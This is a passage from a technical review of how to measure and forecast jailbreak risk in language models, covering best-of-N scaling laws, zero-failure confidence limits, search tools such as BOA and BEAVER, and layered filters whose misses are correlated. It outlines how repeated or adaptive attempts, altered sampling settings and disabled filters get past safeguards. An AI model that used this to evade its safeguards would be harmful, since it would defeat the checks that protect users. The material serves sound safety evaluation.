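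A smaller α therefore means that success grows more slowly at large N. Feng and colleagues say the opposite at one point, but this contradicts their own formula. The mistake would matter to anyone using the formula in reverse to find how many attempts are needed to reach a target ASR:

N ≈ n × [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − target)]^(1/α).

With an ASR@100 of 75 percent and a target of 95 percent, this gives about 7,700 attempts if α = 0.37 and over two million if α = 0.16. Even small changes in α change the estimate a lot, with 0.33 giving about 13,000 attempts and 0.41 about 5,000. In three tests, the reverse forecasts were within 20 percent of the true number of attempts, but they started from 200 attempts and the true numbers were between 223 and 484, which is much easier than predicting thousands.

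The assumption of a Beta distribution passed statistical checks in nine of the twelve combinations. In the other three, too many requests had p close to 0 or 1. A Beta distribution also implies that every request will eventually break. If a share π of the requests can never break, the ASR levels off at 1 − π. Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula that includes π, but they don't show that 100 runs are enough to estimate it.

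Accuracy also depends on how the evaluator divides a budget of runs among requests. In a simulation with 10,000 runs, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten runs on each of 1,000 requests. Real benchmarks rarely have that many requests. With about 8,000 runs on the actual data, the average error was 2.15 points for 159 requests with 50 runs each, only slightly better than the 2.27 points for 40 requests with 200 runs each.

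### Success that grows faster than a power law

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that strong attacks can change the shape of the curve. They compared plain harmful requests with requests to which an automated method had added text chosen to weaken the model's refusals. Without the added text, the share of requests unbroken fell roughly as a power law. With it, the share could fall exponentially. They describe both cases with

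1 − ASR@N ≈ C N^(−ν) e^(−μN).

If μ is zero, this is a power law with exponent ν. If μ is positive, the exponential factor eventually takes over.

The difference comes from the hardest requests. If p gets arbitrarily close to zero for some requests, then μ = 0. If the smallest failure probability, p_min, is above zero, then μ = −log(1 − p_min), which is roughly p_min when p_min is small. On the evenly spread list above, one request in a thousand was still unbroken after 999 attempts. If p ranged from 1 to 100 percent instead, only about 4 in 100 million would still be unbroken.

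*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) reports consistent behavior across several attacks and lists of requests in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Short added texts produced power laws, while long ones produced exponential growth. The strength of the attack relative to the model's training matters more than N alone. Under attack, Llama-3.2-3B departed clearly from a power law, but an OpenAI model that Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5 did not.

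Biroli disputes both the power law and this explanation of the crossover. Biroli's model uses the two budgets introduced earlier, N alterations and M responses to each. For a given request and alteration, the chance that one response is harmful is

p = e^(−s − h/T),

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. Here T is the temperature, s is the request's basic resistance, and h is an extra resistance that varies at random from one alteration to the next. Some requests have a higher s than others, and some tend to draw higher values of h. Five numbers describe the whole list: the average and spread of s, the average and spread of the parameter that governs h, and the correlation between the two.

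When Biroli averages p over alterations, the logarithm of that average approximately follows a bell curve across requests. In one fit to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a typical request has a p of about 1.2 percent, and a request two standard deviations harder has a p of about 0.04 percent. Such a distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a power law requires, so the theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues implies that the exponent keeps rising as N grows.

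Measurements on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agree. The local exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.63 at 300 and 0.89 at 3,000. With an exponent of 0.33, ten times as many attempts would halve the share unbroken, and with 0.89 they would cut it to about an eighth. A line fitted at small N therefore underestimates success at large N, which fits the errors that Hughes et al. and Feng et al. reported.

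Biroli fitted the model to responses from two Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 100 alterations of each of 400 requests and 300 responses per alteration. Biroli then tested the forecasts against a separate run with 10,000 alterations and one response to each. Across the two Qwen models and three ways of labeling responses, forecasts of the share of requests left unbroken were typically off by a factor of 1.04 to 1.23 for Biroli's model, 1.25 to 1.94 for a Beta distribution, and 1.4 to 20 for a power law.

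These factors exaggerate the practical difference when few requests are left. If 2 percent of requests are unbroken, an error by a factor of 1.9 changes the ASR by less than two percentage points. The test did not save any runs, because the fit used 30,000 responses per request to predict the result of 10,000. It is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but it does not show that the method could make forecasts from 100 responses. Most of the experiments altered requests by adding noise to the language model's internal representation of the text. Biroli checked that the statistical model also fits random character changes, but only within a grid of 100 alterations with 50 responses each.

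As long as the number of responses to each alteration (M) is small, doubling it has about the same effect as doubling the number of alterations (N). Beyond a certain point, further responses to the same alteration add less than new alterations would. Based on the fitted values, this point is roughly 6 responses for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 9 for the 7B version, 15 for Gemma-2-9B and fewer than 2 for Llama-3.1-8B. A test with 100 alterations and 100 responses to each is therefore a poor substitute for one with 10,000 alterations.

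### Does the crossover belong to the model or to the list?

Biroli argues that the exponential growth could be a side effect of using a finite list of requests. If all P requests on a list can be broken, the hardest has some probability p_min of being broken on each attempt. Once N is well beyond 1/p_min, nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about that request, and the average share unbroken is about (1 − p_min)ᴺ / P, which is exponential in N for any model. When Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets of the 400 requests, the crossover came later for larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

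The results of Halder and colleagues do not settle the question, because a strong attack raises p for the hardest request on a finite list and so would make the crossover come earlier under either explanation. Repeating the strong attacks on much longer lists could distinguish the two explanations. Once the list is long enough, the crossover should stop moving if there is a real minimum failure probability and keep moving if there is none. Biroli did not run those attacks and tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

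The judge's errors can also create a false minimum in the measured success rate. In Biroli's data for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the crossover came at about 110 attempts with the Granite judge, while the predicted crossover with the stricter HarmBench judge was at about 20,000. Granite flagged about 1.4 percent of responses to the 20 hardest requests, and almost all of those flags were wrong. At that rate, a request that never produced a harmful answer would still appear jailbroken after a few hundred attempts.

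The cause does not matter if a safety criterion covers exactly 200 listed requests, because the exponential end of the curve is then a real fact about those requests. But if they represent all the harmful requests that people might make, the curve would overstate how completely the attack succeeds, because the wider population probably includes harder requests.

| | Assumption | Data and forecast | Average error | Models |
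|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | −log(ASR) follows a power law | First 1,000 attempts, to predict 7,200 or 10,000 | 4.6 points | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models from 2024, and some open models |
| Feng and colleagues | p follows a Beta distribution | 100 responses per request, to predict 1,000 | 1.66 points | GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B |
| Halder and colleagues | Under strong attacks, p has a minimum above zero | Describes the shape of measured curves | – | Models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and GPT-Turbo-4.5 |
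| Biroli | log p follows a bell curve across requests, and p also varies between alterations | 100 alterations with 300 responses each, to predict 10,000 alterations | Share unbroken off by a factor of 1.04 to 1.23 | Forecasts on Qwen2.5 3B and 7B |

SABER is probably the best practical choice for forecasting the ASR at ten times as many attempts, since it needs only 100 responses per request and its errors were small on both a commercial and an open model. The drifting exponent is a reason to expect the true ASR to be somewhat higher than the forecast.

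### When to refuse to extrapolate

None of these results supports a forecast from 100 attempts to a million. The tests on commercial models mostly covered a tenfold increase. Biroli went from 100 alterations to 10,000, but with two small models and a very large set of responses.

An evaluator should also refuse to extrapolate if the answer depends mainly on requests with no hits. Suppose 100 attempts per request break 60 of 100 requests. If the other 40 are unbreakable, the ASR will stay at 60 percent. If each has a 0.01 percent chance of breaking per attempt, the ASR will reach about 85 percent at 10,000 attempts per request. The test can't distinguish these cases, because 40 requests with that probability would produce no hits in all 4,000 attempts about two-thirds of the time. A formula will still give a single number, but it will depend more on the assumed distribution of probabilities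 than on the data.

All the methods assume independent attempts with a fixed p, so they do not apply to attackers who adapt or to services that react to the attempts. An evaluator also cannot reuse α from another attack, model, judge or list of requests, since Feng and colleagues found values from 0.15 to 1.44 across the combinations they tested. Unaudited flags are another reason not to extrapolate, since false flags alone can push a forecast toward 100 percent.

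If none of these problems applies, the evaluator can test the forecast on data already collected. With 1,000 runs per request, for example, the evaluator can fit the method to a random 100, predict ASR@1,000 and compare the prediction with the measured value. The evaluator can also check whether the share unbroken falls by a larger factor from 100 to 1,000 attempts than from 10 to 100. If so, the exponent is rising and a fixed power law will probably underestimate ASR@10,000. A method that misses the measured ASR@1,000 by ten percentage points should not be used for the next tenfold step.

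Reports should give a forecast that passes alongside the measured ASR, not in place of it, and state how many requests had no hits. Preferably, they should give a range of forecasts based on two or more assumptions. If a Beta distribution predicts 80 percent success at 10,000 attempts and a version with unbreakable requests predicts 62 percent, the report should include both figures. The only way to narrow the gap is to run more attempts on the requests that are still unbroken.

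## What can be concluded when no run fails

Suppose an evaluator draws 300 responses to a request and finds all of them acceptable. The measured failure rate is zero, but the model may still fail sometimes. If each response had a 0.1 percent chance of failing, all 300 would be acceptable 74 percent of the time. Finding no failures therefore supports only an upper limit on the failure probability, and that limit depends on the number of responses drawn.

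### The rule of three

If the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them are acceptable is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n.

If none of n independent runs fails, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for n above 30 to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of operations. For 300 runs without a failure, the limit is 1 percent. A model that fails in 1 percent of attempts would get through all 300 runs without failing about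 5 percent of the time, and it would almost certainly fail at least once in the next 1,000 attempts.

The 95 percent means that if p is above the limit, a test of this size will produce at least one failure at least 95 percent of the time. To say how likely it is that p is below the limit, an evaluator also needs a belief about p from before the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer with no useful prior knowledge. After a period without failures, this observer should give even odds that the program will run for as long again before it fails. On that view, an observer who has seen 300 runs without a failure should give only even odds that the next 300 will also have none.

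The limit applies to whatever the evaluator sampled. If the 300 runs are single responses to 300 different requests, the limit of 1 percent applies to the average p across those requests, and any one request can have a much higher p. A request with p = 90 percent would still pass its only run one time in ten.

Upper limits also make poor estimates. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using them as conservative estimates in further calculations may backfire. Suppose 100 requests each pass 300 runs. If we treat the 1 percent limit as the actual p of every request, the average p is 1 percent. But the 30,000 clean runs together give an upper limit of 0.01 percent for that average.

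The evaluator should fix n in advance and keep any failures in the count. If p is 1 percent, each new set of 300 runs has a 5 percent chance of containing no failures, so someone who starts again after every failure has about an even chance of getting a set without failures within 14 tries. With one failure in n runs, the upper limit on p rises to about 4.7/n, so a limit of 1 percent requires about 474 runs.

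Starting again is legitimate if the developer has changed the model, but then the old runs no longer count. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and only a long period without failures seems able to give high confidence that it didn't. Fixing failures one by one also improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving the rare ones for later. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from one control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was about 22 times the mean time to failure, and after 130 it was about 70 times.

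### How many clean runs a strict limit needs

A criterion with an attempt budget N and a tolerance δ requires (1 − p)ᴺ to be at least 1 − δ. Combining this with (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the number of clean runs needed for one request:

n = N × log 0.05 / log(1 − δ).

This is about 300 times the attempt budget for a tolerance of 1 percent, and about 28 times for 10 percent.

| Attempt budget | Clean runs for a 10% limit on any failure | Clean runs for a 1% limit on any failure |
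|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,800 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 280,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 28 million | 300 million |

To keep the chance of any failure in a million runs below 1 percent, p must be about 1 in 100 million or less, so the test needs about 300 million runs without a failure. Even a model whose p is half this limit has only a 22 percent chance of passing.

Engineers met the same difficulty with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for one failure to about 114 years.

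Language models are easier to test because a response takes seconds and a developer can generate many at once. If 10,000 responses run at a time and each takes ten seconds, 300 million runs would take about three and a half days. Cost is a bigger obstacle than time. At a hypothetical tenth of a cent per response, the test would cost $300,000 for one request and $60 million for a list of 200. A judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would also wrongly flag about 300,000 responses per request, and someone would have to check them before concluding that no run failed.

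### When the limit does not hold

The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent, that users will draw from the same distribution as the tester, and that the judge is correct.

If a fixed random seed makes all 300 responses identical, n is effectively 1 and the upper limit on the failure rate is 95 percent, so the runs provide almost no information.

A change of settings can break the assumption that test runs and deployed runs come from the same distribution. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled the same model with the same prompt and saw no harmful responses at temperature 0.7 but four at 1.0. Finding no failures at 0.7 is therefore weak evidence about how a product will behave at 1.0.

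If the judge misses a share m of harmful responses, a clean result limits only the rate of detected failures, p(1 − m), so the upper limit on p becomes 3 / (n(1 − m)). If the judge misses 70 percent, 300 clean runs support an upper limit of 3.3 percent instead of 1 percent.

An adaptive attacker deliberately chooses prompts from a different distribution than the one tested. Suppose that one rewording in 1,000 makes the model fail half the time and the others never do. The average p is then 0.05 percent, and a test with 300 random rewordings produces no failures 86 percent of the time. The resulting upper limit of 1 percent is correct for random rewordings, but an attacker who finds the effective one, by learning from refusals or copying it from someone else, succeeds half the time.

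An evaluator can allow for adaptation by counting each attack campaign as one trial. Suppose an automated attacker carries out 300 separate campaigns, each with up to 100 attempts that build on earlier ones, and every campaign fails. The 95 percent upper confidence limit on the chance that another such campaign succeeds is then about 1 percent, even though the attempts within a campaign depend on each other. This takes up to 30,000 attempts, and the limit does not apply to a more skillful attacker.

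### Dijkstra's remark

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". One failing run disproves a claim that all runs succeed. To explain why testing cannot show the absence of bugs, Dijkstra gave the example of a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. It had 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years.

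The circuit will perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but it must get all of them right because nobody knows in advance which ones users will need. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box can test only a sample of them, and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration of a mechanism's correctness must consider its internal structure.

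The remark has exceptions. An online commentary, *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, notes that testing every input proves correctness when the set of inputs is finite. The interpreter established in this way that the prime-sum program had exactly three solutions. By the rule of three, a test with no failures can also show that failures are rare on a given distribution, though not that there are none.

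Language models have too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states that any sound verifier that treats a model as a black box needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of possible inputs. But an evaluator who can read the model's token probabilities has more than black-box access, and can learn more from each query than whether the model passed.

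### Measuring how close each query came to failing

A single refusal doesn't show whether the model had a one-in-three chance of complying or a one-in-a-billion chance. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows a given behavior. This is p, measured separately for each query. If the behavior is one particular harmful sentence, the evaluator can calculate its probability from the token probabilities without waiting for the model to produce it.

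A thousand queries can therefore provide a thousand different probabilities of failure even if they all end in refusals. The largest of these show how close the model came to failing, and their growth as the evaluator adds queries indicates how likely failures might be in a larger deployment. This differs from extrapolating the success rate on a fixed list of requests because each new query is drawn from a population.

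The method that Jones and colleagues use, called the Gumbel-tail method, has six steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m queries.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Pair each one with S, the share of queries that score at least as high. This is 1/m for the highest score, 2/m for the next, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points. The slope a is negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores.
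5. For a deployment of n queries, set S = 1/n and solve for the score: ψ = −(log n + b) / a.
6. Convert this score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). This is the forecast for the worst of the n queries.

(The paper prints log n − b in step 5, but the line before it in the derivation implies a plus sign.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel type, the share of scores above a given level falls exponentially as the level rises, so its logarithm falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues argue that elicitation scores should be of this type, by analogy with how training improves language models, but they do not prove it.

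If the line is right, −log p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. In the invented example below, the evaluator has 1,000 queries and the factor is two-thirds.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
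| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

An evaluator who sampled one response to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failures. According to the forecast, a set of 100,000 queries probably includes one that an attacker could break with about 60 tries.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured the probability that each query would produce a specific harmful answer from two of Anthropic's 2024 models and from their base models, which had no safety training. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

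Across all sizes of test and deployment, 72 percent of the Gumbel-tail method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk, and 34 percent were underestimates. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the risk in 72 percent of its forecasts. The Gumbel-tail method's average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28 percent of its forecasts outside a factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of these large errors concerned tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

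A specific sentence is also a narrow target, because a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead drew 100 to 500 responses to each query and counted those that contained a key term. In some cases, no query in the test set had an elicitation probability above 50 percent, but at least one query in the larger deployment did. The method predicted that such a query would appear in 75 percent of these cases. This version works without token probabilities, but it takes far more compute.

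The forecasts depend on only ten queries, so they can vary considerably between test sets. They also assume that deployment queries come from the same population as the test queries. The experiments did not include attackers who adapt and covered increases of at most three orders of magnitude. The method is therefore most useful as a warning, because a rising line is a good reason to investigate a model that has not failed in testing, but a flat line does not prove that the model is safe.

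### Searching for one sufficiently likely response

Another approach is to search the model's possible responses directly instead of sampling them. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) define the jailbreak oracle problem: given a model, a prompt, a sampling method and a judge, determine whether any harmful response has a probability above a threshold.

The probability threshold has to depend on length, since every extra token makes a response less probable. Lin and colleagues set it at ε times the average probability of a typical response of the same length. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the search covers responses up to 10,000 times less likely than a typical one. If a typical 100-token response has a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, the threshold is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, far below one in 10,000. The definition therefore doesn't support their description of these responses as jailbreaks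 that may appear once in 10,000 generations.

Their system, BOA, works in two phases. It first draws ten ordinary responses and stops if one is harmful and above the threshold. If not, it searches a tree in which each branch is a partial response:

1. BOA takes the partial response with the highest priority from a queue.
2. It extends this response with each next token that the sampling method allows, and drops extensions that fall below the threshold.
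3. It generates several continuations of each remaining extension, and a judge scores how close they come to a harmful answer. The average score becomes the extension's priority.
4. It returns the extensions to the queue and repeats the process until it finds a harmful response, empties the queue or runs out of time.

Like Floyd's interpreter, BOA keeps earlier choice points and returns to their untried options, which best-of-N jailbreaking does not do. The interpreter always returns to the most recent choice, while BOA jumps to the most promising one anywhere in the tree.

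BOA answers "Sat", short for satisfiable, when it finds a harmful response. The response proves the answer, because anyone with the model can recalculate its probability and check it with the judge. "Unsat" means that the search ended without finding one, and Lin and colleagues say that it holds only for the search conducted. One reason is that BOA considers only the 512 most probable tokens at each step. Another is that it drops a partial response as soon as its probability falls below the threshold for its current length. Since the threshold falls as responses get longer, BOA can drop a response with an unlikely first word and a very predictable remainder that could have qualified once complete.

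Often the search runs out of time before reaching that point. Lin and colleagues gave BOA ten minutes for each of 128 harmful prompts. Their discovery and timeout rates imply the following outcomes for two versions of Llama 3.1.

| Outcome | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Found a harmful response | 31 prompts (24%) | 17 prompts (13%) |
| Ran out of time | 89 prompts (70%) | 53 prompts (41%) |
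| Finished without finding one | 8 prompts (6%) | 58 prompts (45%) |

For the smaller model, BOA found no harmful response to 97 prompts, but it finished the search for only eight of them. A report that listed all 97 as safe would be badly misleading. The paper calls BOA a falsification tool and not a formal verifier, although it also suggests that developers could use BOA to prove that no jailbreak exists above a given probability.

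BOA is more convincing as a way to find failures. On the smaller Llama model, it found harmful responses to 24.2 percent of the prompts, compared with 11.7 percent for ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens. The advantage was much smaller on some other models, such as Gemma 3, where BOA reached 34.4 percent and ordinary sampling 32.0 percent.

The sampling method mattered even more. With top-k sampling, which limits each step to a fixed number of the most likely tokens, BOA found harmful responses to over 90 percent of the prompts on the smaller Llama model. Thirty of the 128 prompts appeared safe under the default settings but failed under every alternative tested. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change these settings, so a test that finds no failures under the defaults covers only part of the risk.

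### Many unlikely responses

Even a complete search of this kind could miss a serious risk, because it looks for a single response whose probability is above the threshold. Suppose a model can express the same harmful answer in a million ways, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million. With a threshold of 1 in a million, the correct result is "Unsat". But the total probability of a harmful answer is 10 percent, so an attacker has a better than even chance of getting one within seven attempts.

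A safety criterion needs the total. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, present a method that calculates upper and lower limits on it. Their program also builds a tree of partial responses, and at each step it extends the most probable unfinished one. It labels the finished responses and adds up their probabilities. If the harmful ones have a total probability V and the unresolved branches a total U, then

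V ≤ p ≤ V + U.

For example, if the program has labeled 60 percent of the probability acceptable and 3 percent harmful, p lies between 3 and 40 percent. Unlike the limit from the rule of three, these limits are certain, and they hold whenever the program stops. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other method can resolve every response above a given probability with fewer evaluations of the model.

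Nazeri and colleagues calculate only the lower limit, but they steer the search toward harmful branches. They also assume that a response stays harmful once it has become harmful, so the program can count a whole branch as harmful as soon as its beginning is. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that a lower limit can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe.

BEAVER can do both in principle. In tests on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, it proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method did with the same budget. The tests covered leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic text. Its guarantees cover how likely a fixed judge is to flag a response, which may differ from how likely the response is to do harm.

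Proving a very small upper limit on p is much harder than proving that a risk exists. To show that p is below 1 in 100 million, the program must resolve and approve more than 99.999999 percent of the probability. If a model gives its most probable token a 90 percent chance at every step, its most probable 100-token response has a chance of only about 1 in 38,000, so nearly all the probability is spread over a vast number of other responses. The method is better suited to short outputs. If a model must answer either "approve" or "deny", a single evaluation gives both probabilities exactly.

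### Proofs about every prompt

These limits apply to a single prompt or a sample of prompts. Formal verification aims to prove that a property holds for every input in a set. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, this is practical only if the set has a structure that the proof can use, such as a pattern that every input follows. It is not practical for the set of all texts up to a given length.

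Verification of other neural networks often uses such a structure. For an image classifier, a verifier can try to prove that no small change in pixel brightness will change the label. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) explains that text has no convenient equivalent of these small changes, because tokens are discrete. The paper instead derives guarantees for classifiers that screen text for harm, using a statistical model of where harmful texts lie in the classifier's internal representation. The proof does not show that new harmful texts will also lie there, which has to be tested empirically.

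Size is another obstacle. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) calls scalability an essential criterion because networks can have millions of parameters, and large language models have billions. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) instead checks probabilistic properties of the generated text over a limited number of steps. None of these methods can currently prove that a general-purpose chatbot will never give a harmful answer.

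Faster methods would not remove every difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini identify two problems with proofs about software. A proof can contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the system rather than to the real system. Better tools can reduce the first problem, but the second is especially serious for language models because nobody has a complete formal definition of "harmful".

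Developers can already establish narrower universal claims by restricting what a system is able to do. In constrained generation, the software rules out every token that would break a rule before it samples each token. If the software works correctly, the chance of breaking the rule is zero for every prompt and run. For example, if a customer service model can only choose among 40 approved replies, a person can read all of its possible outputs in advance. Similarly, an agent without permission to delete records cannot delete them, whatever text its model generates.

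A program must be able to check such rules exactly. They can guarantee that a reply is on the approved list, but not that it is right for a particular customer, who might be harmed by following it. They also protect only the system that enforces them. As Wadhwa and colleagues note, anyone who has the weights of an open model can run it without the restrictions.

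## Testing the whole system, with filters, retries and limits on attempts

An unacceptable draft does no harm if a filter stops it before anyone reads it, so a safety criterion for a product should apply to the system's output. One run of the system may include several drafts from the model. Filters lower the failure probability p, while prices, rate limits and bans lower the number of attempts N.

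Text can reach the user before a safeguard acts. Hughes and colleagues attacked Cygnet, a defended model from Gray Swan. About 90 percent of the responses their classifier marked as harmful included a notice that the defense had interrupted the model, but only after the model had given harmful information. The judge should assess everything the user could see, including text the system later withdraws.

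The test should also use a configuration available to attackers. Hughes and colleagues turned off an optional safety filter in Google's API because an attacker would do the same, so their Gemini results are for the model without that filter. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI, recommends a separate assessment for each major deployment, since a developer may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms.

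### Asking for another draft

Suppose a filter checks each draft and the model writes another whenever the filter rejects one. The defender's search is then existential too, because one acceptable draft is enough. With a perfect filter, retries would solve the problem. If 10 percent of drafts were harmful, three in a row would be harmful only once in 1,000 times.

Real filters make mistakes. Suppose this one misses 5 percent of harmful drafts and wrongly rejects 2 percent of acceptable ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 drafts.

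| | Released | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful drafts | 5 | 95 |
| 900 acceptable drafts | 882 | 18 |
| Total | 887 | 113 |

Of the 887 released drafts, 5 are harmful, so the released failure rate is 0.56 percent. The filter cuts the failure rate by a factor of almost 18, and the system needs only 1.13 drafts per answer on average. But an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.00564)¹⁰⁰, or 43 percent. To keep that chance below 1 percent, the filter could miss only about 1 in 1,100 harmful drafts.

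In general, if the filter misses a share m of harmful drafts and wrongly rejects a share f of acceptable ones, the released failure rate is

pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

This formula assumes that the system retries until a draft passes. That is a bad policy when a jailbreak makes nearly every draft harmful, as the next table shows for the same filter. Each figure is the chance that one attempt ends with a harmful answer.

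| Share of drafts that are harmful | Refuse after one rejection | Refuse after ten rejections | Retry until a draft passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.56% | 0.56% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 99% | 5.0% | 38% | 83% |

In the last row, the filter still catches 95 percent of harmful drafts, but acceptable drafts are so rare that the search usually ends when the filter passes a harmful one by mistake. Stroebl and colleagues found the same limit for any search with an imperfect test, and here it works against the defender. A system should therefore refuse after a few rejections. This would rarely affect ordinary users, since a harmless request would have two drafts rejected in a row only about once in 2,500 times.

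### When the model and the filter share mistakes

The 5 percent has to be the share of harmful drafts *from this model* that the filter misses. A developer may have measured it on a standard collection of harmful texts, which could be easier to detect. Unusual wording that gets a harmful request past the model may also make the answer harder for the filter to detect. Suppose the filter misses 25 percent of the harmful drafts that the model writes. The released failure rate is then 2.8 percent, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeds 94 percent of the time.

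Shared mistakes also reduce the value of a second filter. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the chance that two layers both fail on the same input. If they fail with probabilities m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, it is

m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂)).

Two independent filters that each miss 5 percent of harmful drafts would both miss 0.25 percent. If their misses had a correlation of 0.4, they would both miss 2.15 percent, almost nine times as many.

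Real filters can be this strongly correlated. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested filters that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before they take effect. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5 percent of the 560 actions that the filters were supposed to block. Both judges missed the same action in 5.2 percent of cases, compared with the 1.1 percent expected if their errors were independent. A set of 174 fixed rules alone missed 13.4 percent, but the rules and one of the judges together missed only 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their errors were independent.

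A filter's own accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what it adds. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set missed 20 percent fewer actions by itself but caught no additional actions that a group of three judges had missed. Fixed rules are also brittle. They missed 53 percent of the dangerous actions in a collection they were not written for, even though no attacker in this study was trying to avoid them.

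Using a copy of the same model as the filter is riskier still. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that if one model writes software, defends it and tests it, it will have the same blind spots in all three roles. The paper also cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of the research nonprofit FAR.AI warned that probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, can also correlate a system's defenses because they rely on the same activations.

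Some of the correlation between safeguards comes from the requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and attacked each one separately with the same 100 harmful requests. The average correlation between pairs of safeguards, excluding the strongest one, was 0.585, but it fell to 0.171 once they accounted for how easily the undefended model answered each request. An evaluator should therefore calculate the combined failure rate for each request before averaging across requests.

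Testing each safeguard separately may not predict how the whole system behaves. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six of seven safeguards together, 57 percent of attempts succeeded, compared with the 47 percent expected from the separate tests. The seventh safeguard, a model trained to screen prompts and responses, cut the success rate from 74 to 3 percent by itself, and adding the other six made no measurable difference. A different kind of attack got past the screening model 19 percent of the time.

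The full stack also refused 83 percent of a set of harmless requests, while the separate tests had implied 60 percent. Evaluators should attack the assembled system and also measure its false refusals, because a system that refuses almost everything can meet any safety criterion.

### Models that discard an unsafe start

A model can also learn to abandon a bad answer partway through. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained two small open models to produce a reset marker when a response becomes unsafe and then start again. The software deletes everything up to the marker before the user sees the answer.

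In the first stage of training, the models learned from examples in which an unsafe opening led to a reset and a safe answer. This had little effect, and Llama-3-8B reset on only 0.2 percent of harmful test prompts. In the second stage, the models learned from pairs of responses to prefer a reset after an unsafe opening and to avoid one after a safe opening. Llama then reset on about 50 percent of the harmful prompts. The table shows how often the finished models gave unsafe responses, compared with versions trained on the same data but without resets.

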